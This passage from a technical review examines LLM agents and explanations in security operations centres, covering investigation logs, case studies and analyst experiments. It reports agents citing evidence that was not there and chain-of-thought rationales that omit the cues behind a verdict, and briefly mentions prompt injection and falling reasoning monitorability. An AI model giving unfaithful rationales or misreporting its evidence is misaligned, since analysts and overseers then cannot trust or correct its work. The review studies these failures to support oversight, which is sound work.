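6. **Draft a report.** The analyst receives the verdict, the evidence and a recommended action.

Each query can depend on the answer to the one before. To find out who was using the workstation, the agent takes the network address from the alert, looks up which machine had that address at the time, and then looks up the machine's owner. Networks reuse addresses, so an agent that looks up which machine has the address now may name the wrong person, and everything it finds afterwards will be about that person.

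Designers can guide how the model weighs records. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) instructs the model to compare each suspicious group of records with retrieved examples of normal behaviour and with a list of high-risk combinations of programs and files. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) accepts more "uncertain" verdicts in exchange for fewer wrong ones. This gives analysts more work, but they will look at an alert marked uncertain, whereas they may never reopen one the agent wrongly called benign.

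### The log, the records and the rationale

An agent's report can come with a log of its actions, the records it cites, and a written rationale for its verdict. Designers may offer any of these as an explanation, but an operator has to check each one differently.

| Offered as explanation | What it can establish | How an operator can verify it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of actions | Which queries the agent ran and what they returned | Rerun a query; look for failed, empty or missing ones | Why the model chose those queries and how the results affected its verdict |
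| Cited records | What the monitoring systems recorded | Open the original and compare the machine, time and event | Whether the agent ignored records that point the other way |
| Written rationale | The argument for the verdict | Match every factual claim to a record | Whether that argument led the model to its verdict |

The software that runs an agent's tools should write the log of tool calls, because a model that describes its own actions afterwards may list a query it never ran. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps every tool call and its raw response, so analysts can trace a claim to the query behind it.

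A log is also useful for finding gaps. If the agent concludes in its report on the workstation that there is no sign of a stolen password, but the log contains no search of login records, the conclusion has no basis. An empty search result also needs care, because it may mean either that no such event occurred or that the agent misspelled the machine's name.

Operators can use a checklist to examine the rationale. With the one in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), they check whether the report confirms that the observed behaviour matches the attack pattern behind the alert, whether it covers related alerts from around the same time, and whether it takes account of what the site allows.

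### A convincing report with an unsupported verdict

Suppose an agent writes this about the workstation, which the SOC knows as WS-117 (the case is invented):

> The connections are consistent with the weekly inventory scan. Maintenance record M-204 confirms an approved scan of the office network today between 9:00 and 10:00, and the activity began at 9:02. No further action is needed. **Verdict: benign.**

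The analyst opens M-204. It exists, it has today's date, and it approves a scan from one server, INV-02.

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody approved a scan for this morning | M-204 lists one from 9:00 to 10:00 | Supported |
| The activity falls within that period | The first connection was at 9:02 | Supported |
| WS-117 was carrying out the approved scan | M-204 names only INV-02 | Not supported |

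The last claim is missing from the rationale, but the verdict depends on it. A program that checked only whether M-204 exists, or whether the times are correct, would find no fault. The analyst has to work out what the record would need to contain to support the verdict, and then compare the machine, the time and the activity. The right verdict for now is "uncertain", because the mismatch does not prove an attack. The next step is to check the login records.

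Banstola and colleagues found similar mistakes on real tickets. In one case, a Windows machine had contacted a public service that reports a computer's internet address. Some password-stealing malware uses such services, so the alert included a link to a page about one malware sample as background. The agent reported the sample as though it were on the machine, although it wrote in its draft that no matching program activity had turned up there. On another ticket, the agent named a suspicious web domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any tool result. The analyst discovered this by asking where the domain had come from.

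The invented domain is easier to detect automatically, because a text search for it in the log would return nothing. The malware sample and the page about it were both real, so somebody had to read the alert and notice that the page was only background. Banstola and colleagues also cite a study by Kramer and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or introduced factual errors.

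### Dividing an investigation among several agents

Some designers split an investigation among separate agents. Kojukhov and Bovshover (2026), in *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity*, propose agents that detect signals, form hypotheses, add context, explain decisions and apply policy. Another component uses the agents' levels of uncertainty and disagreement to decide whether the system should act, gather more evidence or pass the case to a person.

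If the system stores what each agent passes to the next, engineers can look for the point where a mistake entered. The mistake about M-204 might leave this trail:

| Agent | What it passed on |
|---|---|
| Detection | WS-117 contacted 180 destinations from 9:02 to 9:07 |
| Hypotheses | An inventory tool, or an intruder's scan |
| Context | Approved scan today, 9:00 to 10:00 (M-204) |
| Explanation | The activity matches an approved scan |

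The context agent left out the server's name. The explanation agent never received the full record, so its account was accurate to its input but still misled the analyst. An engineer could find this fault quickly from the table. However, the hand-off may also have caused the fault, because a single agent would have had the whole record when it wrote the report. Designers can reduce this risk by passing on the original record with any summary.

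More agents also produce more text. If five agents each write 160 words, an analyst who reads 240 words a minute will spend more than three of the roughly five minutes available for the case reading them. An agent's name, like the name of a module inside a detector, shows only what its designers intended it to do.

Kojukhov and Bovshover expect their architecture to make security systems more interpretable. They tested it on CIC-IDS-2017 and NSL-KDD with added noise, and report higher accuracy, fewer false positives and better-calibrated confidence than with simpler designs. These results don't show whether a person can follow the agents' work. Researchers could test that directly by planting mistakes like the one about M-204 in recorded investigations, giving analysts either a single-agent or a multi-agent version, and counting how many mistakes they find in five minutes.

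### Whether a rationale reflects the computation

A rationale can be factually correct and still misdescribe how the model reached its verdict. Researchers have mostly studied this with chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues showed that models can reach an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then write a chain of thought that justifies it on other grounds. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted errors into them and found that models could still reach the correct answer. If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is altered in these ways, it probably did not depend on that reasoning.

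*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common way to test for hidden cues:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is a different answer chosen at random.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases mention the hint.

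A SOC could adapt this by adding a comment to old tickets saying that a senior analyst believes the alert is benign. Suppose the comment changes the agent's verdict on 40 of 200 tickets, and the rationale mentions the comment in 12 of those 40. The other 28 rationales omit something that probably affected the verdict. Engineers should also run the original tickets twice, because some verdicts will change by chance.

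Real tickets contain many such cues, including severity labels and colleagues' notes. An intruder can add more by putting instructions in a file name or web address that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing language-model tools for resistance to this technique.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* criticizes the hint test, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because a short account may leave out one influence and describe the others correctly. The opposite error is also possible, because a model can mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. The experiments behind this argument used small models of up to eight billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the larger models in some commercial agents.

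Results also vary with the model and the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though the comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. The paper also cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the answer it shows the user, so an analyst who reads only the final report may see the less reliable account.

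A related property, monitorability, is how well a person or program can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. Accurate reasoning can still be hard to monitor if it omits an important factor. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

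Engineers can test a rationale by removing the evidence it relies on, much as they would remove a feature to test an attribution. For the workstation, they could run the agent 20 times with record M-204 and 20 times without it. If the agent gives a benign verdict 19 times with the record and 18 times without, the record made little difference, even though it is the main reason given in the rationale. But another record may have supplied the same information, as with duplicate features.

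An analyst can safely close a ticket if the cited records justify the verdict, even when the agent's rationale does not reflect what the model computed. Such a rationale is a bigger problem for the detection engineer, because it is a poor guide to how the agent will handle the next alert.

### Giving the model the protocol's rules

Some errors occur because the model lacks specialist knowledge. Kaneko, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *PAIEL*, studied this problem with industrial protocols such as BACnet, which controls heating, lighting and other equipment in buildings. Their system explains a single packet:

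1. It reads the packet's fields and finds the code for the requested operation.
2. It looks up that code in a database built from the protocol's specification.
3. It searches the specification for related passages and, in the full version, condenses them.
4. It puts the packet, the definition and the passages into the prompt, and the language model writes the explanation.

One packet, a request for a device to write to a file, contained the field "Record Data: 12". Without the added context, the model's explanation wrongly gave 12 as the length of the data in bytes. With the specification's definition, it correctly gave 12 as the content to be written. Both explanations sound equally plausible, but an analyst investigating a possible attack on a building would need to know what the packet wrote.

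Kaneko and colleagues compared the full system with the same model without added context. One of the researchers, a network expert, rated explanations of 19 captures from a real building on a five-point scale. With the added context, relevance rose from 3.18 to 3.82, but accuracy barely changed, from 4.86 to 4.84. Adding only the retrieved passages lowered accuracy to 4.60, which suggests that the precise definitions matter.

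They also report a "faithfulness" score, the fraction of an explanation's statements that are supported by the supplied context. On public BACnet data, the full system averaged 0.876, against 0.844 for retrieved passages alone, with another language model as the judge. The score measures agreement with the supplied text, but doesn't show whether that text is relevant or whether the explanation reflects the model's computation.

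Seven SOC analysts then compared the two versions on their own packet files, again rating them from 1 to 5:

| Statement rated | Without context | PAIEL |
|---|---|---|
| Would want to use it | 2.57 | 4.29 |
| Reduces analysis time | 3.86 | 4.43 |
| Easy to read | 3.71 | 3.29 |
| Helps tell normal from abnormal traffic | 3.43 | 3.29 |

The analysts preferred PAIEL but did not find that it helped them recognise abnormal traffic. A specification defines what a write command does, but only the site's own records can show whether someone was supposed to send it. The reported time savings are also opinions, because Kaneko and colleagues did not time the work.

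### What analysts asked a chatbot

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined how analysts used a language model that could not investigate anything by itself and had no access to the internet or the SOC's own systems. They analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems, sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Use of the model was voluntary.

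The largest group of queries, 31%, was about computer commands, typically in the form "what does this do?" Another 22% were requests for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11% were about code, scripts or search patterns. Three quarters of the conversations with more than one query had only two or three. Use grew from fewer than ten queries a day in the first few months to more than 30 in early 2024, although one analyst sent about 600.

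Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts wanted help understanding evidence but kept the decisions for themselves. This may be partly because company rules barred confidential data from the queries, and a model without access to a SOC's logs is poorly placed to assess an alert. The researchers did not check whether GPT-4's answers were correct, so the study shows what analysts found worth asking but not whether the answers helped. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, plans a follow-up covering two years of use.

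### An agent in a working SOC

Banstola and colleagues studied an agent that could search a SOC's systems itself. Two doctoral students spent about 14 months as tier 1 analysts in the SOC of a large university, where most of their colleagues were also students. They worked regular shifts and kept field notes. They found that analysts spent much of their shifts copying values from one system to another and waiting for results, and only a small part deciding on alerts.

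The researchers therefore built an agent, the Companion, to gather evidence and draft reports while analysts made the final decision. It ran on the SOC's own hardware, mostly with a 30-billion-parameter model, so no sensitive data left the organisation. Its tools could read records but not change anything. Analysts could watch each step, ask follow-up questions and rewrite the agent's standing instructions to suit their routines.

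For the last four months, experienced analysts could choose to use the Companion on live tickets. The researchers compared its drafts with the analysts' final reports for 108 tickets from late April to the end of July 2026. Six analysts took part, but three handled 100 of the tickets.

| Part of the draft | Tickets on which the analyst kept or agreed with it |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 (91%) |
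| Recommended action | 74 (69%) |
| Verdict | 72 (67%) |

Analysts usually either kept the draft almost unchanged or wrote their own report. The median similarity between the draft and the final report was 96.7%, though even a report written from scratch scored about 50%. On 34 tickets, analysts deleted the recommended action, often while keeping the evidence.

Most disagreements about verdicts arose because the Companion gave fewer definite verdicts than the analysts did. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Of the 26, 15 came from one rule about a service that lets people reach their own computers from outside the network. Analysts knew that students at this university often used the service, but none of the Companion's tools could supply that fact. Adding it to the standing instructions might have helped, but a better explanation of the alert would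 not have.

The Companion classified seven tickets as malicious that the analyst classified as benign. The researchers attributed one of these disagreements to a clear error by the Companion, its confusion about the malware sample. They considered the other six to be matters of judgement, mostly about how much weight to give an address's clean reputation.

Analysts at first distrusted the Companion's text even when it was correct, and they used it on only three tickets in the first four weeks. The researchers then made the tools save a screenshot of every page they looked up, and analysts kept at least some of these screenshots on 95 of the next 105 tickets. In the last four weeks of the deployment, they used the Companion on 48% of all the SOC's tickets. A new report layout and changes in who was on shift also affected use, so the screenshots may not account for the whole rise.

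The model could write a false sentence about a lookup but could not produce an image, so a screenshot was good evidence of what a page contained. The page could still be irrelevant. For example, a genuine screenshot of the page about the malware sample would not have been evidence that the machine was infected.

Analysts sent the agent follow-up messages on only 17 tickets. In these, they asked for raw evidence six times and for an explanation once. The drafts and screenshots may have been sufficient, or analysts may have checked less than they should have.

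The Companion probably saved time, but the evidence is rough. Two of the three main users closed tickets in a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes. They estimated that tickets took 10 to 20 and about 15 minutes by hand, respectively. The third took 20.6 minutes, longer than that analyst's estimate for a routine ticket (8 minutes) and within the range for a complex one (20 to 30). The researchers estimated an overall saving of 30% to 50%. The measured times include interruptions, so the actual work was shorter, but nobody timed comparable tickets without the Companion.

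Agreement between the analysts and the Companion does not prove that their answers were accurate. The analysts read the Companion's draft before deciding, and no independent expert reworked the tickets, so the study cannot show how often both were wrong. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion and may have avoided difficult ones. Banstola and colleagues evaluated a system they had built themselves, in a single university SOC, and changed it during the study. *Non Disruptive Disruption* describes six months of similar fieldwork in a corporate SOC, where the alerts and working practices may be quite different.

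### How many SOCs use these systems

Current adoption figures come mainly from companies that sell the technology. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI in which 39% of respondents used AI in full production for tasks such as incident response and threat hunting. The same percentage used it for autonomous investigations. Respondents reported that 55% of alerts were never investigated, and that only 2% of organisations fully investigated every alert. Dropzone AI benefits if agents seem common and necessary, so these figures need independent confirmation.

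Independent research is still limited. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit discussions in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* because so little was known about how practitioners use the autonomous tools that vendors advertise. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), based on interviews with 25 SOC practitioners, lists six earlier studies of AI in SOCs, only two of which covered generative AI.

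*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) attributes operators' distrust of agents to the opacity of AI decisions. The university study suggests a more practical cause, which is that analysts could not check the agent's evidence. They used the Companion far more once the researchers added screenshots that let them do so, even though its model was just as opaque as before.

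## Measuring whether explanations improve operators' decisions

Analysts may like a system that explains its outputs, and use it often, without making better decisions. Banstola and colleagues saw use of their agent grow at a university SOC, but they had no comparison group, so the fieldwork could not show whether decisions improved. To find out, a team has to run an experiment that gives analysts alerts whose true cause the team already knows, varies only what the display shows, and counts the analysts' mistakes.

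### Three displays of the same alert

The basic experiment compares three displays. For the workstation, they might look like this:

| Display | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| Alert only | The flow records and the machine's entry in the asset database |
| Alert and score | The same, plus the score of 0.97 |
| Alert, score and explanation | The same, plus "180 destinations (usually 12), 70% of connections without a reply (usually 3%)" |

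Researchers can measure the detector's contribution by comparing operators' decisions with and without its score, then measure the explanation's contribution by adding it to the score. Some researchers leave out the score-only display. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) criticise an earlier experiment by Lundberg and colleagues for this omission. Five anaesthetists used a model that predicted low blood oxygen during surgery and explained its predictions with SHAP. The system seemed to improve their decisions, but nobody saw the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions alone may have produced the improvement.

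A fourth display can list randomly chosen features as a placebo. If analysts do as well with it as with the real explanation, the content of the real explanation is not helping them.

No analyst should judge the same alert twice, because they may remember it. With 60 alerts, one group of analysts could see alerts 1 to 20 without a score, 21 to 40 with a score, and 41 to 60 with a score and an explanation. Two other groups would see the same alerts with the displays rotated. The order of the displays should vary too, since people get faster with practice and slower when they are tired.

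### Including the detector's mistakes

If the detector is right about every alert in the test, an analyst who accepts all its verdicts gets a perfect result. Bono (2025) faced this problem in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, which tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported by staff. The agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono created errors by reversing some verdicts and attaching plausible justifications. For example, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 received the justification written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

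A SOC's test of explanations needs to include both false alarms and missed attacks. Analysts usually see only activity that scored above the threshold, so the team has to add some attacks that scored below it.

The proportion of attacks in the test set can also affect the results. In an experiment on online fraud, Jesus and colleagues made half the transactions fraudulent, although the real proportion among transactions sent for review was about 15%. Analysts who expect mostly legitimate purchases may judge such a set badly. A SOC may still need to add attacks to have enough of them to test. If so, it should tell the analysts what proportion to expect and adjust the results to reflect the proportion in its normal traffic.

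### Counting mistakes separately from trust

One overall percentage can hide the result that matters most, so the team should record at least five measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Correct decisions | Share of all alerts handled correctly |
| Missed attacks | Share of malicious alerts that analysts dismiss |
| Time | Minutes per alert, including the senior analyst's time on escalated cases |
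| Overreliance | Share of the detector's errors that analysts accept, minus the share of the same alerts they get wrong without its help |
| Reported trust | Answers to a questionnaire |

The subtraction is necessary because people also make mistakes on their own. The comparison below applies it to Bono's trial, using 52 security analysts who worked without the agent and 56 who saw its verdict and could open a short rationale. Each judged 25 emails.

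| Type of email | Wrong without the agent | Wrong with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent correct | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless, agent correct | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless, agent called it malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious, agent called it harmless | 17% | 46% |

Overreliance on wrong "harmless" verdicts was therefore 29 percentage points (46 − 17). For wrong "malicious" verdicts it was only 6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

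In each queue, the agent had correctly judged 19 harmless and four malicious emails and misjudged one of each. At the published rates, analysts would classify about 68% of the queue correctly without the agent and 83% with it, but they would miss about 18% of the malicious emails without it and 19% with it. The agent prevented many false alarms, but extra misses on the malicious email it misjudged offset its benefit on the four it recognised.

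Bono concludes that a SOC can automatically close emails the agent labels harmless, because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. The same figures can also support keeping human review. If 50 of 1,000 cleared emails were malicious, the same proportion as in the test, analysts would catch about 27 that automatic closure would miss. Whether catching them is worth the time needed to review all 1,000 emails depends on the organisation.

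Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The trial also cannot separate the rationale's effect from the verdict's, because the same analysts received both.

### How many decisions a test needs

Small tests easily miss real improvements. Suppose analysts are right 75% of the time with a score, and the team wants to detect a rise to 80% with an explanation. The number of decisions needed for each display is approximately:

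n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false finding to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.16) / 0.0025, or about 1,090.

| Rise to detect | Decisions per display |
|---|---|
| 75% to 80% | 1,090 |
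| 75% to 85% | 247 |
| 75% to 90% | 97 |

Three displays would need about 3,270 decisions. At five minutes each, that is more than 270 hours of analysts' time.

The formula assumes that decisions are independent, but decisions by the same analyst are correlated because analysts differ in skill. Suppose each analyst uses only one display and judges 20 alerts, and the correlation between decisions by the same analyst is 0.05. The required sample then grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, to about 2,130 decisions from 107 analysts per display. Having every analyst use every display removes much of this problem because each analyst's decisions with one display can be compared with their own decisions with another. The team still needs many different alerts, because even a thousand decisions about the same four alerts wouldn't be good evidence of how the displays affect decisions about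 other alerts.

Measuring the effect on missed attacks requires an even larger test. If 15% of the alerts are malicious, collecting 1,090 decisions about malicious alerts takes about 7,300 decisions in total. Few SOCs can collect that many, so they may have to include a higher proportion of attacks in the test or settle for detecting only large effects.

### Experiments in which explanations added nothing to a score

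Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, ran two experiments on non-security alerts, with 159 participants in total. In one, 102 students judged whether a random forest was right when it predicted, from five features, that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw ten predictions with the model's score, then the same ten again with SHAP values added.

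The students were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. A difference this small could be chance, but that does not show that SHAP had no effect. The researchers therefore ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points in either direction. Reported mental effort was also practically the same. One weakness of the design is that the students had already answered once and may have been reluctant to change their minds.

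The other experiment avoided this by showing each prediction with SHAP to some of its 57 participants and without SHAP to the rest. Its predictions were about pupils' mathematics grades. It also found no significant difference, but its estimate was much less precise. The results were compatible with anything from SHAP halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6.

SHAP did change how people reasoned. For one pupil, 11 of 29 participants mentioned absences when they had SHAP, compared with two of 20 without it. Drawing attention to a feature evidently isn't enough to improve decisions if the person still can't tell whether the prediction is right.

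Amarasinghe and colleagues tested three professional fraud analysts on familiar work. The analysts reviewed real transactions from a large online shop and approved, declined or escalated each one. The shop's model had already approved the safest transactions and declined the riskiest, so the analysts reviewed only the uncertain ones. The study used seven displays, with 500 transactions for each.

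The researchers also gave mistakes realistic costs, assuming that a shop lost 0.8 times a purchase's value by declining a legitimate one and three times its value by approving a fraudulent one, or $80 and $300 on a $100 purchase. "Revenue lost" in the table is the total loss as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned, including customers' future business.

| Display | Time per decision | Correct | Fraud caught | Revenue lost | Analyst "sure" |
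|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 12% |
| With score | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 24% |
| Score and Tree SHAP | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 27% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 33% |
| Score and LIME | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 36% |
| Score and random features | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | – |
| Score and irrelevant features | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | – |

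The score made the analysts faster, partly because they escalated fewer cases. The researchers counted each escalation as ten minutes, so the drop in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Adding real explanations slowed the analysts down again and made them more confident, but didn't significantly improve accuracy or revenue. Analysts were most confident with LIME, which also had the highest loss, although the difference in loss could be due to chance.

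The fraud-caught column deserves more attention than overall accuracy. Each display was tested on 500 decisions, but only about 75 involved fraudulent transactions, so the fall from 49.3% to 38.4% with Tree SHAP is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a gain of five percentage points to a loss of 27. The experiment was too small to rule out serious harm.

The analysts always began with the transaction alone, then received the score, and used the explanations last, so practice may explain some of the changes. Three analysts are also too few to represent the profession. The comparison with the earlier experiment by Jesus and colleagues is still useful, because the same three analysts took part in both. That experiment found that explanations improved accuracy, but it used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate transactions, offered no option to escalate, and counted all errors equally.

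Confidence scores do not always improve decisions either. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 72-person experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which trust rose and fell with the displayed score, but decisions did not become more accurate. Explanations of single predictions had no significant effect on trust beyond that of the score.

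### Experiments in which people did better

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people make better decisions when they see less information. The system selects the groups of features most relevant to an alert, such as packet counts or payload information. It learned to do this by imitating simulated analysts, because the team had no records of real analysts. Thirteen people, twelve of whom had never used an intrusion-detection system, then classified network alerts.

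| | All features | Features chosen by ContextBuddy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.4% (34 of 52) | 86.5% (45 of 52) |
| Time per alert | 187 s | 142 s |
| Confidence in own answer | 79.9% | 84.6% |
| Trust in the explanations | 5.23 | 4.95 |

Both displays included SHAP explanations and typical values for each feature, so the gain came from narrowing the display rather than adding an explanation. Trust in the explanations fell slightly while accuracy rose, which is another reason to measure the two separately.

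Each person judged only four alerts per display: a true positive, a true negative, a false positive and a false negative. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from the false positive, which nobody had classified correctly when the display showed all the features. The improvement may therefore depend heavily on a few alerts.

Participants also used a version that let them switch between the selected features and the full set, and their accuracy was again 65.4%. Some found that the two views suggested different answers and did not know which to follow. Everyone used this version last, so tiredness may have affected the result. Singh and colleagues plan to repeat the study with professional analysts, who might make better use of the option to switch.

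*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four displays in a study of 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. One display, a hybrid, showed a confidence bar and let the user open a written rationale.

| Measure | Confidence | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
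| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

These results favour letting analysts open more detail when they need it. However, each person judged four simulated alerts per display, for a total of 96 decisions per display. If those decisions were independent, the 17-point advantage of the hybrid over the confidence bar would have a 95% interval of about 5 to 29 points.

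Rajhans reports stronger evidence than this, with an F statistic of 18.42. F compares the variation between displays with the variation that remains after allowing for each person's general ability. Each person made only four decisions with each display, so chance would usually leave enough variation to keep F near 3. The participants must have performed remarkably alike for F to reach 18.42.

Every display also included some form of explanation, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done without one, although the confidence bar comes close to a score-only display. Rajhans's "trust calibration" is a score from a trust questionnaire. Trust is calibrated when people trust the system more when it is right than when it is wrong, and a single questionnaire score cannot show that. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, and describes the design advice as preliminary.

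*PiMRef* (2025) tested whether a phishing detector's explanations helped twenty volunteers without formal security training judge ten emails. Those who saw the explanations were significantly more accurate and about 13.5 seconds faster per email. The harmless emails were genuine security notices whose urgent tone resembled phishing, so explanations could help by pointing to better evidence than tone. The result is promising for warning ordinary staff, but trained analysts may already know what evidence to look for.

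### Improvements that come from the threshold

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, address a problem that an attribution cannot solve, which is how high a score has to be before an analyst should act. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a needless investigation, the analyst should escalate when the probability of an attack is at least:

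1 / (1 + 10) = 0.091, or about 9%

At those costs, an analyst who sees "12% likely" and closes the alert would make an expensive mistake. The proposed display therefore shows a corrected probability, a label for uncertain cases, and a recommendation based on this threshold.

Chowdhury and Tanvir used fixed rules instead of human analysts in their evaluation on UNSW-NB15. With a random forest, a rule that escalated at a threshold of 0.5 missed 27,400 attacks and raised 12,034 false alarms. The recommended rule missed 77 attacks and raised 18,007 false alarms. These results strongly support choosing thresholds according to the harm each type of error causes, but they do not show that people would follow the display.

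The simulation's safety rule also had no effect. It escalated alerts with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55 as "uncertain", but the 0.091 threshold had already escalated them all.

Chowdhury and Tanvir plan a trial with 25 students and 15 practitioners. It would measure cost-weighted errors and time, and vary the order of the displays. Every participant would judge the same alerts three times. The plan suggests shuffling the alerts, but that will not stop people from recognising an unusual one.

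### The work of reading explanations

An explanation takes time to read and more time to check. Singh and Mulgund (2025), in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*, call this work "explanation load". They interviewed 12 threat analysts, detection engineers and security chiefs, who described four effects:

- Attention moves from the original activity to the system's reasons, confidence scores and evidence trails.
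- Trust goes through cycles of deference and scepticism.
- Teams develop set procedures for settling disagreements with the system.
- People decide whether to overrule it partly according to how easily they could defend the decision later.

The University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes the same line of research, with 32 interviews, and gives second opinions and dual approvals as examples of such procedures. Neither figure is large, and interviews cannot show how much time explanations take.

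In the fraud experiment, Tree SHAP added 16 seconds to the average decision. As a rough estimate, the same delay on the 1,099 daily alerts calculated earlier would add almost five hours of work, more than half of one analyst's shift. To be worthwhile, an explanation that takes this long to read has to prevent some mistakes or save time later in the investigation.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the experiments' different baselines. Amarasinghe and colleagues added explanations to a score that professionals could already use, while Singh and colleagues removed distracting features from a display that already had explanations. A positive result for one change doesn't contradict a negative result for the other.

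Explanations also help more when people can check them easily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the task alone. An analyst can confirm "180 destinations" by opening a list, but would have to redo a calculation to check "unusual variance in packet gaps" and would probably accept the statement instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

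Expertise may reduce overreliance. In the studies that *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed, overreliance was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that found a strong effect had hired online workers who knew little about the subject and had an incentive to finish quickly. But experience alone is not a sufficient safeguard. Bono's participants were security analysts doing a familiar task for performance-related pay, and they still accepted many wrong "harmless" verdicts.

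Explanations vary in quality. Fraud analysts rated random explanations poorly but decided about as well with them as with real ones, which suggests they largely ignored explanations of any kind. If the real explanations misdescribe the detector, a test using them would reveal little about whether accurate ones help, so the fidelity tests described earlier should come first.

Early experience with a system may also have a lasting effect. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) reports that people who met a misleading recommendation early remained sceptical, while others gradually stopped checking. Participants also accepted confident wording more readily than cautious wording. The evidence is weak because the paper does not state the number of participants, and it says everyone saw the same sequence of alerts, so it is unclear how only some met an early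 error. A team can still allow for a possible effect of early errors by varying when the planted errors appear.

### When trust rises but accuracy does not

A team may find that analysts like an explanation and feel more certain, yet make as many mistakes as before. The team should first check whether the test was large enough to detect a useful improvement. If it was, they should treat the extra confidence as a risk and look at how analysts handled the planted errors.

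Suppose a SOC obtains these results (the figures are invented):

| | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% |
| Detector's wrong "benign" verdicts accepted | 25% | 40% |
| Reported trust (1–7) | 4.6 | 5.8 |

The explanation helped analysts with some alerts and made them less careful with others. The SOC should not release this display to the triage team, even though most analysts would probably want it.

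The designers can try making the explanation easier to check, for instance by linking each measurement to its flow records and showing any evidence against the verdict. They can also ask analysts to record a provisional decision before they see the score. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces overreliance. But this takes extra time, and Singh and colleagues warn that such methods can make experienced analysts rely too little on a system that is right. A SOC could reserve the extra step for alerts where a mistake would do serious damage.

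After each change, the team should repeat the test with new alerts. If accuracy still does not improve, the team can remove the explanation from the triage screen and keep it for detection engineers, who use it to look for shortcuts. The triage experiment did not test that use. The SOC can also keep planting a few known errors in the normal queue, in a way that cannot trigger a real response, to see whether analysts become less careful over time.

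### Testing a modular display

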